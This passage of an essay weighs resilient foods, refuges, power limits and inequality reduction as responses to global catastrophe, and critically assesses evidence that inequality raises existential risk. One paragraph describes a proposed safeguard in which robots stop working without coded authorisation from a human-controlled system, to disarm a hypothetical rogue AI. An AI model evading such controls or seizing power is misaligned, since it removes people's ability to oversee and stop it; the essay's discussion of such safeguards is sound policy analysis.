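Denkenberger and colleagues study foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on methane. They cite an estimate that about 90% of people would starve if something blocked the sun for five years and the world had only its present food stocks. Storing enough ordinary food for everyone would be very expensive, and filling the stores quickly would push up prices and leave millions more people malnourished.

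The published paper compares resilient foods with AI safety research. The version of its model that used the survey gives about 84% confidence that even the hundred-millionth dollar spent on these foods would do more for humanity's long-term future than money spent on AI safety. Some of its authors work on resilient foods, though two of the four have also published on AI safety. They warn that nobody can predict civilisation's long-term course well. The comparison also dates from 2022, and AI has since advanced much faster than most forecasters expected, so it is better evidence that food research is cheap than that it should come before AI safety now.

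These foods would help most after a nuclear war that left much of the world's industry intact. They would help less after a collapse of the power grid, which would stop many of the factories that make them. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a worst case in which farming fails completely, and finds that replacing it with industrial food before stocks ran out might be possible but is "by no means guaranteed". Production would be easier to expand if companies were already selling these foods in normal times. The long-term effects of living on some of them are uncertain.

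More food would not necessarily make survival more equal. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that losing 10% of the world's harvest could kill 500 million people who could no longer afford to eat, although richer people could make up the shortage by wasting less and feeding less grain to animals. Egalitarians should therefore want both new foods and agreements on exports and rationing, which governments would find much easier to negotiate before a famine than during one.

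Some people will say this money should go to people who are poor today. Denkenberger and Pearce (2016), in *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food to address agricultural catastrophes globally*, estimate that preparing alternative foods would cost at most $400 per life saved, far less than donors typically pay to save a life in a poorer country. But these are expected lives, so the figure depends on how likely the disaster is. If their estimate of that probability is ten times too high, the upper figure becomes $4,000, and the advantage over ordinary aid could disappear. Donors who help poor people now can also check whether the help arrived.

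A prioritarian has reasons both to help people who are poor now and to prepare for future disasters. People who are poor now are already badly off, but the victims of a future famine would be poorer still, and most of the children among them would die having had very little lifetime welfare. The two aims conflict less when one measure serves both. A rural clinic or a grain reserve helps in ordinary years and would also make survival in a disaster more equal. Shared medicines are especially valuable if only living people count. In a pandemic that killed 5% of humanity, an egalitarian with λ = 1 would give each further death 1.9 times its utilitarian weight.

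Public refuges, by contrast, matter most when nearly everyone dies. Their value comes almost entirely from later generations. If refuges turned a third of AI extinctions into disasters with a few survivors, e would fall from 3% to 2% and p would rise from 9% to 10%. That would be an improvement unless r × δ for those extra disasters exceeded 1. The residents and their rules would matter a great deal, since a handful of founders could shape every later society.

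### Limiting power before and after

Limits on concentrated power address lasting hierarchy most directly. Suppose half of all disasters with survivors would lead to a lasting hierarchy (r = 0.5), and that it would destroy 60% of the future's value. Halving r would then preserve 1.35 percentage points of the future's expected value, nearly half as much as eliminating the 3% risk of extinction that the experts estimated. The limits would also protect against seizures of power that killed few people, which the 9% risk of a disaster with survivors doesn't include.

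Gruetzemacher would consider a recovery inadequate if it restored infrastructure but concentrated power or closed off humanity's future options. One of the technical safeguards he proposes would make robots stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from a system under human control. This could disarm a rogue AI, but it could also concentrate power after a disaster, because whoever held the codes could decide whose robots worked. Gruetzemacher would require two people to approve restarting the energy supply after a shutdown. Egalitarians could ask for the same rule for authorising robots, and for the two people to come from different institutions, so that no one could use the safeguard to take over.

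### Would less inequality prevent disasters?

Lower inequality would give poor people more means of surviving a disaster, and it might also make a disaster less likely. Schmidt and Juijn argue for this second effect in rich countries. They consider only income inequality within such countries, and suggest several ways it could endanger the long-term future:

- Wealthy groups may gain control of public institutions and use them for short-term profit.
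- People may trust each other and their governments less, and so become less willing to pay for shared protection.
- Political divisions may deepen and raise the risk of conflict, which makes arms races and the hasty release of dangerous AI more likely.
- Rich countries may emit more greenhouse gases.

Schmidt and Juijn also discuss ways that reducing inequality could raise existential risk. Rich donors fund much of the work on existential risk, and greater equality might speed up economic growth, which could bring dangerous technologies sooner. Schmidt and Juijn reply that modest redistribution of income would leave plenty of large donors, and they find the overall effect of growth hard to judge.

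The argument that inequality makes an AI disaster more likely is somewhat speculative, as its proponents acknowledge. Some of their evidence is striking, such as a correlation of up to 0.95 between income inequality and polarisation in the US House of Representatives. But two trends that rise over the same decades will correlate closely whatever their causes, and polarisation may itself add to inequality by blocking redistribution. The argument also requires that inequality deepens polarisation, that polarisation raises the risk of conflict, and that conflict makes an AI disaster more likely. If each of these had an independent, even chance of being true, all three would be true only one time in eight. Even if all three were true, the size of the effect would be unknown.

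Their best evidence on disasters is Kahn's finding that more equal countries had lower death rates from natural disasters, after controlling for national income. This concerns deaths once a disaster has begun, so it bears more on severity than on p. They also leave global inequality aside, so their argument gives little guidance on the gap between a country with vaccine factories and one without.

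Jehn, who led the review of safe places, goes further in a preprint with colleagues, *Inequality's contribution to global catastrophic risk*, which concludes that redistribution is "necessary to avoid the worst catastrophes". They draw on research into past collapses and present disasters, and cite democracies' low death tolls, especially where inequality is low, and their greater investment in preventing global catastrophes. In a post announcing the preprint, Jehn (2026) describes two ways that inequality does harm. It destroys trust and the sharing of information, which makes collective action harder, and it damages democracies, which he considers the best hope of surviving future hazards.

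Comparisons of this kind can't support that conclusion. Equal democracies also tend to be rich and well governed, which may explain their low death tolls. Storms and floods in one country are a doubtful guide to a disaster that affects every country at once. The greatest danger from AI may come from a few companies and governments racing each other, and distributing income more fairly among ordinary citizens would not necessarily slow them down.

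The history of collapse has another weakness as evidence. Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality* summarises a talk in which Luke Kemp traced every major societal collapse to inequality that had weakened society from within. But nearly all large states have been very unequal, including ones that lasted for centuries. To show that inequality made collapse more likely, historians would have to show that the states that fell had been more unequal than similar states that survived. Jehn reports in *The people's history of collapse* that Kemp's analysis matches many of his own conclusions, but both rely on much of the same historical record, so their agreement adds less support than two independent studies would.

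The evidence on catastrophic risk is too weak to justify by itself the spending on inequality that Ayala-López proposed. It can add to the case for redistribution, which already has good support from benefits to people alive today that would remain even if no disaster came. The design of particular measures matters too. Jones describes dams that displaced marginalised communities and biofuel subsidies that raised food prices, although both were supposed to reduce the dangers of climate change. An emergency grain reserve could do similar harm if a government filled it during a shortage, but could help poor people twice if the government bought grain after good harvests and sold it cheaply after bad ones.
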